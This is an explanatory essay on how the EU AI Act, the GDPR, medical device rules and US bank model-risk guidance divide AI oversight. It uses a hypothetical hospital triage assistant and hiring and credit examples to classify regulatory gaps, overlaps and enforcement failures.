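# Separate rules for AI data, models and applications, and the harms that fall between them

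## How the law divides AI into data, models and applications

No single body of law governs artificial intelligence. In the European Union and the United States, the rules come from several legal instruments, and each applies to one kind of thing: personal data, a trained model, a product with a stated use, or a regulated firm such as a bank. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) covers AI systems and, in a separate chapter, the large models inside them. An *AI system* is the product or service that people use. A *model* is the trained mathematical component inside it that turns inputs into outputs, and one system may contain several. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 (GDPR) covers the handling of personal data, with or without AI. Medical device laws cover software with a medical purpose, and American bank supervisors publish guidance on the models that banks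 use.

### One triage assistant and the rules around it

In a hypothetical case, a public hospital in the EU buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. Patients describe their complaint at a screen, and the assistant ranks them by urgency for the nurse on duty. A start-up built the assistant on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which a larger company rents to other firms. The start-up then tuned the model, meaning it continued the training on narrower material, here several thousand old patient letters from the hospital.

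The letters contain health data, so they fall under the GDPR and processing them requires a special justification. The main duties rest on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The hospital is the controller for the letters as medical records. If the start-up tunes a product to sell to other hospitals as well, it is probably a controller too and needs its own legal ground. The AI Act changes almost none of this. One of the few exceptions permits the processing of sensitive data to find and correct bias, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

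The AI Act calls the company that trained the general-purpose model its *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider's duties concern the model itself, and it need not know that the model is used in an emergency department. It must document the model and pass information to the firms that build on it. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that if the model is among the most advanced, the provider must also notify the Commission and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

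The start-up is the provider of the assistant, and its obligations depend on the *intended purpose*, the use that the maker states for the product. Under the AI Act, this includes what the maker says in sales material as well as in the instructions and technical documents, so the start-up cannot advertise triage and disclaim it in the manual. If its documents describe software that estimates how ill a patient is, the software is normally a medical device, and an independent assessor usually has to approve it before sale. The need for outside approval makes it a *high-risk system*, subject to the AI Act's strictest requirements for uses that it permits. If the documents instead describe a tool that orders the queue without making a clinical assessment, it is probably not a medical device, but it is still high-risk because emergency patient triage is on the Act's own list of sensitive uses.

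The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat triage tools this way. Whether the use is on the list depends on what the provider wrote, even if a nurse confirms every ranking. If the start-up had sincerely described the same software as a tool for summarising letters, it would not be high-risk on the Commission's reading, even if staff later used the summaries to rank patients. Responsibility can then move to the hospital, because Article 25 of the Act makes a user who repurposes an ordinary system for a listed use its provider, with a provider's duties. A busy hospital might well not notice that it had taken on those duties.

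The hospital is otherwise a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The hospital is also the GDPR controller for the information patients give through the screen.

Outside the EU, different rules would apply to the same software. If the start-up sold it to a hospital in Ohio, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to decide whether its intended use made it a device. If the start-up reworked it to sort loan applications for a large American bank, the bank's supervisors would consult the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI,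 which carries out tasks with some independence.

Side by side, the regimes look like this:

| Regime | What it covers | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | AI systems sold or used in the EU | A banned practice, an intended purpose that makes the system high-risk, or a use that calls for disclosure | Provider and deployer, with lesser duties for importers and distributors | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | Bans and disclosure duties apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
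| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do many tasks | Placing the model on the EU market; extra duties for the most capable | Provider of the model | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| GDPR | Processing of personal data | Any such processing, with or without AI | Controller, and any processor acting for it | National data protection authorities and courts | Applies in full |
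| EU medical device regulations | Products with a medical purpose, including software | The maker's stated purpose; duties grow with the risk class | Mainly the manufacturer | National authorities; outside assessors check all but the lowest-risk devices | In force; a proposed revision is pending |
| FDA device rules (US) | Devices, including some software | Intended use in diagnosis, treatment or prevention | Mainly the manufacturer | FDA | In force; some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt |
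| Bank model-risk guidance (US) | A bank's statistical and other quantitative models | Use of such models, chiefly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | The bank | Federal Reserve and two other bank agencies, through supervision | New text since April 2026, not binding; generative and agentic AI outside its scope |

### Why the regimes differ

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. It gives people rights over data about them, such as access, correction and erasure, which they can enforce against the controller. It offers much less to someone whom an AI system harms while handling their data lawfully.

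The AI Act comes out of product-safety law, the tradition behind the CE mark on toys and lifts, which regulates things placed on a market. Before selling a product, the maker states its purpose, works out the risks, writes the documentation and completes a *conformity assessment*, a check by the maker or an outside body that the product meets the legal requirements. This procedure works well for a lift, which has one manufacturer and one job, but fits a general-purpose model badly because such a model has no single purpose to assess. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI by the risk of its use. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. That chapter sorts models by their capabilities, so the Act combines two ways of classifying AI.

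Model-risk guidance protects the soundness of banks. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and give losses, misstated accounts and poor management decisions as examples. Under that definition, a model that wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant is a problem mainly to the extent that the bank loses business. Protecting the applicant is left to fair-lending law. The guidance also uses "model" more broadly than AI lawyers do, to mean any complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. A bank faces no supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

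### The four parts of the AI Act and its two product lists

The first part of the AI Act prohibits certain practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The July 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

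Most of the Act's text covers high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks across the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design for human oversight and accuracy. Transparency duties cover a looser group of systems. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and certain synthetic content must be marked. The fourth part is the chapter on general-purpose models. More than one part can apply at once. For example, a triage assistant that chats with patients could be a high-risk system that is subject to a disclosure duty and contains a separately regulated model. The Act imposes almost no duties on most AI systems, such as spam filters.

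Whether a system is high-risk depends on two annexes. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, such as employment, credit, policing and emergency services, and the list is closed unless the European Commission amends it. A system on the list is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles individuals. If a developer tried to avoid the list by splitting the triage assistant into a transcriber, a summariser and a ranker, each modest on its own, the Commission would treat them as one system wherever their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This determines how the assistant is classified but adds no duty for the company that trained the underlying model.

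Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The annex has two sections, and the difference between them matters a good deal:

- Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Here the AI Act's requirements apply directly, on top of the product law. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing on what that means for devices: the second layer reaches roughly Class IIa and above, out of classes that run from I to III, and most in vitro diagnostics.
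- Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment and, since July, machinery. Here the AI Act applies hardly at all by itself. EU rule-makers must instead take its high-risk requirements into account when they write technical rules under the sector's own law.

The EU already integrates AI rules with product law in two ways. Makers of surgical robots must comply with two statutes, while makers of car braking software in practice have to comply with only one. The proposed revision of the medical device regulations would move medical AI towards the arrangement for cars.

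### What applies now and what comes later

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems. It came into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have begun. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

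- 2 February 2025: definitions and the first eight prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: the Act's general start date, which covers most transparency duties and brings the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: the ninth prohibition, and the duty to mark synthetic content for generators that were on the market before August.
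- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for products under Annex I, a year later than planned.

The version of the triage assistant that estimates how ill patients are needs approval as a medical device today, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to it from August 2028. The version that only orders the queue will be subject to those duties from December 2027, but until then neither device law nor the high-risk chapter applies to it. A hospital that installed it this month would have to satisfy little more than the GDPR and the Act's disclosure duties. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the hospital counts as a public authority, however, even an unchanged system must comply by 2 August 2030.

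### Gaps, overlaps and rules that nobody enforces

Arguments about fragmented AI law often conflate three different complaints. One is *overlap*, where the same actor owes the same or a similar duty under two legal instruments. For example, a start-up may have to run one risk-management process for its medical device file and another for the AI Act. This costs money and may delay a useful product, but it does not obviously leave patients less protected.

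A *gap* exists when no instrument placed a duty where the harm arose. A *scope gap* opens when no definition covers the system, as with generative AI under the American bank guidance. In a *threshold gap*, a system of a regulated kind falls outside the rules because of its size, risk class or stated purpose. The queue-ordering assistant is in a *timing gap* until December 2027. A *hand-over gap* would appear if the model company knew that its model misreads certain dialects, but that knowledge never reached the start-up or the hospital.

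The hardest failure to pin down is the *combination failure*, in which each part meets its own rules but the parts together cause harm. Suppose the assistant sends a woman with sepsis to the back of the queue, and the nurse, who has seen it be right for months, does not check its decision. A data protection authority might find that the hospital had handled her data lawfully. A device regulator might find that the software performed within its stated error rate, and the Commission might find that the model's provider had documented everything.

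In an *enforcement failure*, by contrast, a rule covered the harm but nobody prevented or pursued it. If the hospital had handed over its patient letters without a legal ground, it would have broken the GDPR, and a new statute would add little unless somebody had the staff and the will to apply it.

Harm from an AI system therefore doesn't by itself show a gap in the law. That depends on who owed which duties to whom at the time, and whether anyone tried to enforce them. Legislators can trim overlaps and close gaps by extending definitions, but an unenforced rule needs investigators more than redrafting. It is unclear how much of the harm that AI systems cause falls between the instruments because of how the law divides AI, and how much would have happened under a single, well-integrated law that nobody enforced.

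## What theory predicts about divided oversight

Scholars of administrative law debated divided authority decades before anyone regulated AI, mostly among American federal agencies. Some thought that when several regulators share a problem, they tend not to take responsibility for it. Others thought that adding a regulator is a cheap safeguard against the failure of one. The two views lead to different predictions about the AI Act, the GDPR and the bank guidance.

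### Why regulators may leave a shared problem alone

In the textbook tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the gain from an extra cow and splits the damage with everyone else. *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the American law professor William Buzbee, applies this reasoning to regulators. It describes predictable incentives to do too little, even about widely recognised harms, wherever a problem has many potential regulators. A regulator that takes on the problem pays for the staff, the evidence and the lawsuits but shares the credit with the others, and if nobody acts, each gets only a small part of the blame. Much political theory, by contrast, assumes that governments regulate too much.

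This can happen even when the law has no gaps. Suppose the hospital's triage assistant ranks patients too low when they speak the local language badly. The data protection authority could open a case about unfair processing, the device regulator about a safety problem, and an equality body about indirect discrimination. But each could reasonably decide that one of the others was better placed to act. If Buzbee is right, complaints would be passed from office to office, and there would be long delays over harms that several officials know about. Responding to an AI scandal by creating another regulator with a partial mandate might make things worse.

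The same thing can happen between levels of government. *A Biotechnology "Regulatory Commons" Problem* (2021) examines three Hawai'i counties that passed their own ordinances where local, state and federal powers overlapped and did not match the problem. The EU similarly splits powers between the Commission and national authorities.

Some regulators deny that they have any power over a problem. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, doubted the common view that agencies try to expand their power, for which the evidence is mixed. An agency may prefer to guard the territory it has, or to avoid areas that are controversial or bring it into conflict with other agencies. Gersen's examples of such "under-reaching" are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the FDA, which for years said the same about tobacco before changing its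 position. The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA in 2007. It had ruled against the FDA's new position in 2000, and Congress gave the agency power over tobacco only in 2009. An agency's claim that it has or lacks power is therefore poor evidence of what the law allows, and a regulator's statement that an AI product lies outside its remit still has to be checked against the statute.

Sometimes the statute really does leave part of a problem uncovered because lawmakers have divided authority incompletely, which Gersen called *underlapping* jurisdiction in a 2006 article. Underlap is likely wherever a new kind of product appears after lawmakers have settled their definitions. The American bank guidance, which excludes generative AI, is a partial example, since examiners keep their general powers.

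Overlap on paper may also shrink in practice. *Duplicative Delegations* (Marisam, 2011) found many separate provisions in the US Code that could reasonably be read as granting the same authority to different agencies. Most were unintended or a by-product of something else. The agencies would constantly collide if they all used this authority, and Marisam thought the usual result was abdication. We should therefore expect fewer agencies to act on an AI harm than could do so.

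### What a second regulator is good for

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It opens with a pilot who had a rudder problem but landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, which Landau credited to the airliner being "a very redundant system". In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he answered reformers, who tend to see a duplicate office as waste, that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". He was especially suspicious of neat designs for problems that nobody yet understands, where "the economy will be false and the control a ritual". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations*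 (2018) makes a similar case for finance, arguing that lawmakers who face an uncertain future should diversify, as investors do, and accept more overlap.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose that a reviewer misses a dangerous fault one time in ten. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots, both miss it one time in ten, and the second review adds nothing. Aircraft makers learned a similar lesson in 1982, when a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and temporarily lost all four engines. Engineers had thought a total failure nearly impossible because the engines were backups for one another, but the ash affected all of them. Two AI regulators that both rely on the developer's own test results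 have the same weakness, because a fault that those tests miss will get past both regulators.

Unlike engines, regulators choose how hard to work. Ting's (2003) *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* presents a game-theoretic model in which a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies get a task, and the agencies choose their own policy or effort. Extra agencies can help the principal when none of them shares its aims. When one already does, the others help less, and several agencies may even do worse than one because each relies on the others to act. This is close to Buzbee's worry, though Ting reaches it by studying redundancy.

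A more basic difficulty in applying Landau to AI is that his argument requires two checks on the same thing. Here, the data protection authority examines the hospital's use of the patient letters, the Commission examines the general-purpose model, and a device assessor examines the finished product. If the assessor misses a fault in how the assistant ranks sepsis, the other two will probably not find it, because they are examining other things. Landau's argument therefore supports the present arrangement only where duties overlap, as they will for much medical AI once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply on top of device law. By the same reasoning, moving machinery into Section B of Annex I last July spared manufacturers some paperwork but may have removed a second check that protected the public.

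Overlap can also stop firms from shopping for a regulator. After the financial crisis, Congress tried to make American bank supervisors coordinate better. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argued that Congress had failed to consider creating more overlap, which might have prevented banks from choosing the weakest supervisor as their only one. A developer such as the triage start-up makes a similar choice when it words its product's intended purpose. That wording would matter less if another authority had power over the product regardless of how it was described.

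### Coordination between agencies

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, accepted parts of both arguments. Several agencies give insurance against the failure of one: if the offshore-drilling regulator is lax, a Coast Guard inspection may still turn up an unsafe rig. Several agencies also produce quarrels, inconsistent rules and inaction. Freeman and Rossi thought "redundancy" too blunt a word for this, and separated four arrangements, each of which has a rough counterpart in AI:

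- *Overlapping functions*, where two agencies have essentially the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. The double risk-management duty on makers of medical AI comes closest.
- *Related assignments*, where each agency has a slice of one larger task. Fifteen federal agencies play a part in American food safety. The EU's division between models and systems belongs here.
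- *Interacting assignments*, where agencies with different missions have to cooperate, as wildlife officials and border police do on federal land. Data protection authorities and hospital inspectors are in this position.
- *Concurrence*, where every agency has to agree before anything happens, as with some power lines across federal land. Nothing in the AI regimes matches this exactly, although a hospital may need both a legal ground for its data and an approved device before it can switch a product on.

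When agencies have overlapping functions, the main risk is waste. When they must all agree before acting, each has a veto. For AI, the worrying arrangement is related assignments, in which agencies have distinct but closely related roles, because Freeman and Rossi thought it could worsen systemic risk when fragmentation is severe and no agency is responsible for the whole.

They doubted that anyone plans these arrangements in full. Legislators may divide authority to reach a compromise, to use different kinds of expertise or to make lobbying harder. Often one majority adds new powers to those left by earlier majorities, until the result is something that nobody would vote for as a whole. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which was added during negotiations to a proposal about uses, partly fits this pattern.

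Freeman and Rossi favour coordination because merging agencies is politically hard, but the effect depends on how agencies coordinate. The American pesticide statute provides that the EPA "may consult" other agencies, which adds little to what it could do anyway. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult the wildlife services, and an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works almost as a veto. Some coordination needs no statute. Officials from several departments met over lunch for twenty-five years to share information. This suggests that a bare duty to cooperate will change little in AI oversight unless a regulator faces some consequence for ignoring another.

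### The view that AI already has plenty of law

All of this assumes that the gaps are worth worrying about. In *AI Applications and Regulation*, Viljanen and Parviainen (2022), two lawyers at the University of Turku, disputed that assumption, or at least the popular version of it, that AI law is in its infancy. They applied Finnish law as it stood before the AI Act to two semi-fictional cases.

In one case, a car assembly company has to hire 400 people within a few weeks. It wants an AI tool to find applicants, screen their applications, test them and analyse video interviews. The GDPR applies to both the developer and the employer, and restricts decisions made without human involvement. Under Finnish law, employers also need applicants' consent to collect data about them from sources other than the applicants themselves, including social media. Separate statutes limit the use of health data,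 aptitude tests and background checks, while others require the employer to collect information such as residence permits. Anti-discrimination law covers the outcome of the hiring, and an employer with at least thirty staff must negotiate with them before changing its recruitment practices. The two lawyers named nearly twenty Finnish statutes, none of them written for AI.

The other case supposes that Koronavilkku, Finland's real contact-tracing app for COVID-19, had issued quarantine orders. The GDPR might have allowed this if parliament had passed a law to authorise it, but Finnish constitutional law did not allow it. A parliamentary committee that interprets the constitution had already ruled, in a dispute about immigration decisions, that public authorities may not automate decisions that involve discretion. A search for "AI law" would not have found that rule, since the text of the constitution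 does not mention automated decisions.

From these cases, Viljanen and Parviainen identified five layers of rules. Rules on data are at the top, followed by rules for particular AI applications, general AI rules, rules for an activity whether or not it uses AI, and, at the bottom, general law such as tort, criminal and discrimination law. The deeper the layer, the harder it is to know in advance what a rule requires, because that often isn't settled until a court decides.

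This is good evidence that an AI system outside the AI Act is still subject to other law, but weaker evidence that the law leaves no serious gaps. The two lawyers said that they chose fields where the law looked dense, and that some industrial AI faces hardly any specific rules. They also mapped only the rules on paper and did not examine whether anyone at the car company would have obeyed them or whether any authority checked. Still, if general law reaches most harms to job applicants, as their findings on the bottom layer suggest, then harm to applicants in Finland is more likely to come from rules that nobody applied, or that nobody could interpret in advance, than from a missing statute.

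Dense law can still leave the working system unexamined, and a little arithmetic shows how.

### Two calculations

Suppose the car company buys a CV screener from one firm and a video-interview scorer from another, and interviews only people who pass both. There are 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Each tool, tested alone, passes 500 people from each group, so an auditor who compares pass rates finds no difference between the groups in either tool.

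In group A the two results are independent, so half of those who pass the CV screener also pass the interview scorer, and 250 people, or 25%, get through. In group B everyone who passes one tool also passes the other, perhaps because both respond to the same way of writing and speaking, so 500 people, or 50%, get through. Group A's pass rate is therefore half of group B's. A common American rule of thumb treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the best group's rate as a warning sign.

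The share of a group that passes both tests equals the share that passes one multiplied by the share of those people who also pass the other. Separate audits of the tools don't measure that second share. If each test passes half the group, the combined rate can be anywhere from 0% to 50% without changing either audit's results. The direction of the bias can also depend on how the company combines the tests. Suppose each test passes half of group A and half of group B, but 25% of group A and 50% of group B pass both. Requiring both tests favors group B, while interviewing anyone who passes either test favors group A, 75% to 50%, even though the tools are unchanged.

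The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento studied this kind of problem in general in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They worked mainly with "individual fairness", which requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly, and then extended their results to many definitions that compare groups. They showed that algorithms that are fair alone can be unfair when combined, and that apparently unfair algorithms can form a fair system. For instance, if one test passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another does the opposite, then assigning each applicant to one of them at random with equal probability passes 50% of both groups. A regulator who checked the tests one by one might ban both. Dwork and Ilvento also gave methods for combining algorithms while preserving fairness. Their theorems don't show how often fair parts combine unfairly in real systems.

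Anti-discrimination law would cover the hiring outcome in the Finnish case, because it applies to how the employer treats applicants. But someone has to compare the final pass rates, and neither vendor has them.

The same kind of blindness can arise with a single model when its surroundings change. Take a diagnostic model with a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80 out of 100 people who have the disease, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90 out of 100 who do not. A doctor who sees a flag wants to know a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who are really ill. That depends on how common the disease is:

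| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of the ill) | 160 | 16 |
| False flags (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 ÷ 240 = about 67% | 16 ÷ 114 = about 14% |

When a diagnostic model is used in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, two in three of its flags are correct. In a general practice where 2% have it, only one in seven is correct, even though the model, its documentation and its test results are the same. Doctors in the general practice may learn to ignore the flags, including the correct ones.

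The calculation also overstates the model's accuracy in general practice, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Patients there often have milder or earlier disease, which is harder to detect. Only the clinic and the practice know how common the disease is among their own patients, and only the developer may know the model's error rates. Nobody can do the calculation unless one side shares its figures with the other.

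### Six kinds of failure and the evidence for each

A rule can prevent a harm only if several things go right. Its definitions must cover the system, the system must meet the threshold at which the duty applies, and the rule must be in force. Whoever knows about the danger must tell whoever can act on it. Someone must check how the parts work together, and an authority must enforce the rule.

Each condition can fail on its own, which gives the six kinds of failure named earlier: scope gap, threshold gap, timing gap, hand-over gap, combination failure and enforcement failure. None of the writers discussed here proposed this list, which combines their arguments with the two calculations. Gersen's underlap produces scope gaps, and also threshold gaps when the line falls within a regulated category. Freeman and Rossi describe powers added over the years, which make timing gaps likely, and related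 assignments, which make hand-over gaps likely. The hiring example is a combination failure. The diagnostic example is also one if the model's developer and the clinic each did what the rules required, but it is a hand-over gap if the developer did not share the error rates. Buzbee's commons and Marisam's abdication lead to enforcement failures.

The kinds look alike from outside, since in every case somebody suffers harm and no regulator stops it. They need different evidence.

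| Failure | Evidence that would show it | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | A reading of the statutes, ideally by a court, under which no instrument reaches the harm, general law included | An agency that disclaims a power it has |
| Threshold gap | Systems just below the line that cause harm comparable to those above it; makers who rewrite a stated purpose to stay below | A line that lawmakers drew low on purpose, with little harm beneath it |
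| Timing gap | Harm between two dates, and a past or future rule that would have covered it | An old system that stays exempt even after the new rule begins |
| Hand-over gap | Records that one party knew of the danger, and that the party able to act did not | A danger that nobody had discovered |
| Combination failure | Tests of the parts and of the whole on the same cases, in which the parts pass and the whole fails | A part that would have failed an honest test |
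| Enforcement failure | A duty in force, a breach, and an authority that could have acted and did not | A rule so vague that nobody could tell whether the firm had broken it |

A lawyer can establish a timing gap with just the statute book and a calendar. Establishing a hand-over gap usually requires internal documents, which tend to emerge only through litigation or a regulator's demand. Combination failures are the hardest to find by reading, because every file is in order. Researchers have to run the whole system to find them, so experiments that test a model alone and then with its users are especially important for this question.

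One harm can also involve more than one failure. If the triage assistant misranks a patient this month, the high-risk duties may not yet apply, the developer may have known of the weakness, and the GDPR authority may have ignored a complaint. It then helps to ask which single change would have prevented the harm. For example, starting the duties earlier would not have helped if nobody would have enforced them.

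### Whether one regulator would do better

The obvious remedy for divided oversight is a single AI regulator with power over data, models and products. It would remove one cause of trouble, which is agencies waiting for each other to act. It could also demand the missing numbers from both vendors in the hiring example.

The arithmetic, however, does not depend on the number of regulators. A single authority that tested the CV screener and the interview scorer separately and approved both would pass the same unfair hiring process. A single authority that approved the diagnostic model once, on patients from specialist clinics, would not know that six in seven of the model's flags were false in a general practice. To catch these problems, it would need a duty to examine the combination where it is used, and lawmakers could give that duty to one of several regulators just as easily.

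A merger may also preserve the old divisions inside the new agency. Freeman and Rossi pointed to the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed more than forty agencies and units after the attacks of September 2001 and still had disputes over who ran drug-trafficking cases. They thought merging the American financial regulators would turn a problem between agencies into a problem within one. Similarly, an AI authority with data, model and product divisions could lose a complaint between them. Outsiders would find the failure harder to notice, and no rival agency would have a reason to point it out.

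Checking parts also has a practical advantage that neither Buzbee nor Landau had to consider, because there are far fewer parts than ways to combine and use them. Ten general-purpose models, ten document collections and ten user interfaces make thirty parts but 1,000 possible systems. If each system is used in 100 hospitals with different patients, there are 100,000 situations. A regulator can test thirty parts, but nobody will test 100,000 situations in advance, so any regime, merged or divided, will approve most things in pieces and leave some testing until the system is running. The hospital is then the only party that sees both the rankings and what happened to the patients. It has no particular reason to count its own mistakes unless somebody requires it to, and its figures do little good elsewhere unless they reach the people who approved the parts.

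## The EU AI Act and the GDPR compared

The AI Act and the GDPR both apply across the economy, and most AI systems that judge people fall under both. If separate rules for data, models and applications leave systematic gaps, some of those gaps should appear between these two laws. Credit scoring is a good test because the AI Act lists it as a high-risk use and it requires personal data, which the GDPR regulates.

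### One credit score under two laws

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software vendor. The vendor trained the system's model on a million old loan records to estimate each applicant's chance of default. A loan officer sees the estimate and decides whether to lend. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller for its applicants' data. The vendor is probably the controller for the training records, since it chose to build a product from them.

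Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so the GDPR applies in full wherever the system handles personal data. The vendor could pass its conformity assessment, put a CE mark on the product and still have broken the law by training on records it had no right to use.

From December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin for listed uses, the bank and the vendor will have to satisfy both columns of this table:

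| Duty | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The controller needs one of six grounds for any use of personal data | No ground needed, and almost none supplied |
| Data quality | Data about each person must be accurate and limited to what the purpose needs | Training data must be relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible |
| Transparency | The controller tells people what it does with their data and why | The deployer tells people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them |
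| Logging | The controller keeps a record of its processing activities | The system records events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs |
| Human review | People can demand human intervention in decisions made solely by machine | The provider designs for human oversight, and the deployer appoints competent people |
| Impact assessment | The controller assesses any processing likely to bring high risk | Some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights |
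| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure, objection | An explanation of the system's role in a significant decision |

Some of these pairs cover different faults, even though they look like duplicates. Suppose one of the million records wrongly shows that a freelance designer defaulted on a loan. The GDPR entitles her to have it corrected, even though one wrong entry makes no measurable difference to the model. If instead every record is correct but hardly any of the borrowers were freelancers, the GDPR's accuracy rule doesn't cover the problem, but the AI Act requires the vendor to address it.

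The rules on human review differ in a similar way. The GDPR's safeguard applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might hope to avoid it by having an officer approve every credit score. However, the Court of Justice has treated a score as a decision where lenders rely heavily on it. The AI Act's oversight duties apply whether or not an officer approves the score.

The record-keeping duties under the GDPR and the AI Act are becoming more different. A GDPR record describes kinds of processing, such as scoring loan applicants, while an AI Act log shows what the system did on a given day. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reports that the European Parliament voted on 24 November 2026 to exempt firms of up to 1,000 employees from some GDPR record-keeping, subject to the Council's approval. The exemption does not cover processing likely to result in high risk,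 so a small lender that scores applicants would probably still need the record.

The AI Act can affect whether a developer has a legal basis under the GDPR for processing personal data. Private developers mostly rely on *legitimate interests*, which requires a genuine interest, a need for the data, and a balancing test showing that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, argued in a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Foundation that the AI Act changes the balancing, because its safeguards become part of what a careful firm should have done. A vendor that ignored them would find it hard to call its interest legitimate. However, complying with the AI Act does not create a legal basis where there was none.

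Hacker's wider complaint, as summarised in heise online's *AI regulation*, was that the AI Act is poorly coordinated with other digital laws and with rules for finance, health care and cars. One example was AI-based credit assessment. But the study also found some coordination in finance, where the Act takes account of banks' existing quality-management systems.

### What the European Parliament's study counted as a gap

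The most detailed comparison of the two texts is *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025). The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned it to find out how the AI Act interacts with eight other digital laws and the EU's general framework for product rules. The researchers analysed the laws and reviewed academic and policy literature. They looked for overlaps, where both laws impose identical or similar obligations; gaps, where neither law covers a topic that one of them logically should; and inconsistencies, where obligations contradict each other or their combined burden is out of proportion to the risk.

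For the GDPR, the study lists eight points of contact:

- Overlaps: the two impact assessments; transparency and human oversight; security and record-keeping.
- Inconsistencies: the balancing test for legitimate interests; the use of sensitive data against bias; the split between enforcement authorities.
- Gaps: people's rights over data inside a model; the *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised settings in which firms test AI.

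Neither of the two gaps quite fits the study's definition. The GDPR applies in full in the sandboxes, but national authorities may interpret it differently, so a pilot using health data could be lawful in one country and impossible in another. Graux and colleagues call the difficulty with data inside a model an implementation problem and deny that the law fails to address it. Overall, they conclude that the main challenge is the two laws' cumulative weight and misalignment rather than an absence of law.

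That is fairly good evidence against a large scope gap between these two texts, because the team looked for one. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the committee wanted to know how Europe could have a competitive AI industry, which directs attention more to burdens on firms than to people whom no rule protects. The comparison also takes laws two at a time, so it would miss a failure that involves a third, such as banking or discrimination law. Comparing the texts cannot show whether authorities will enforce them. Graux and colleagues expected parallel investigations and inconsistent remedies, since data protection authorities enforce one law and market surveillance authorities mostly enforce the other. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would suggest the opposite risk, that each authority leaves the case to the other.

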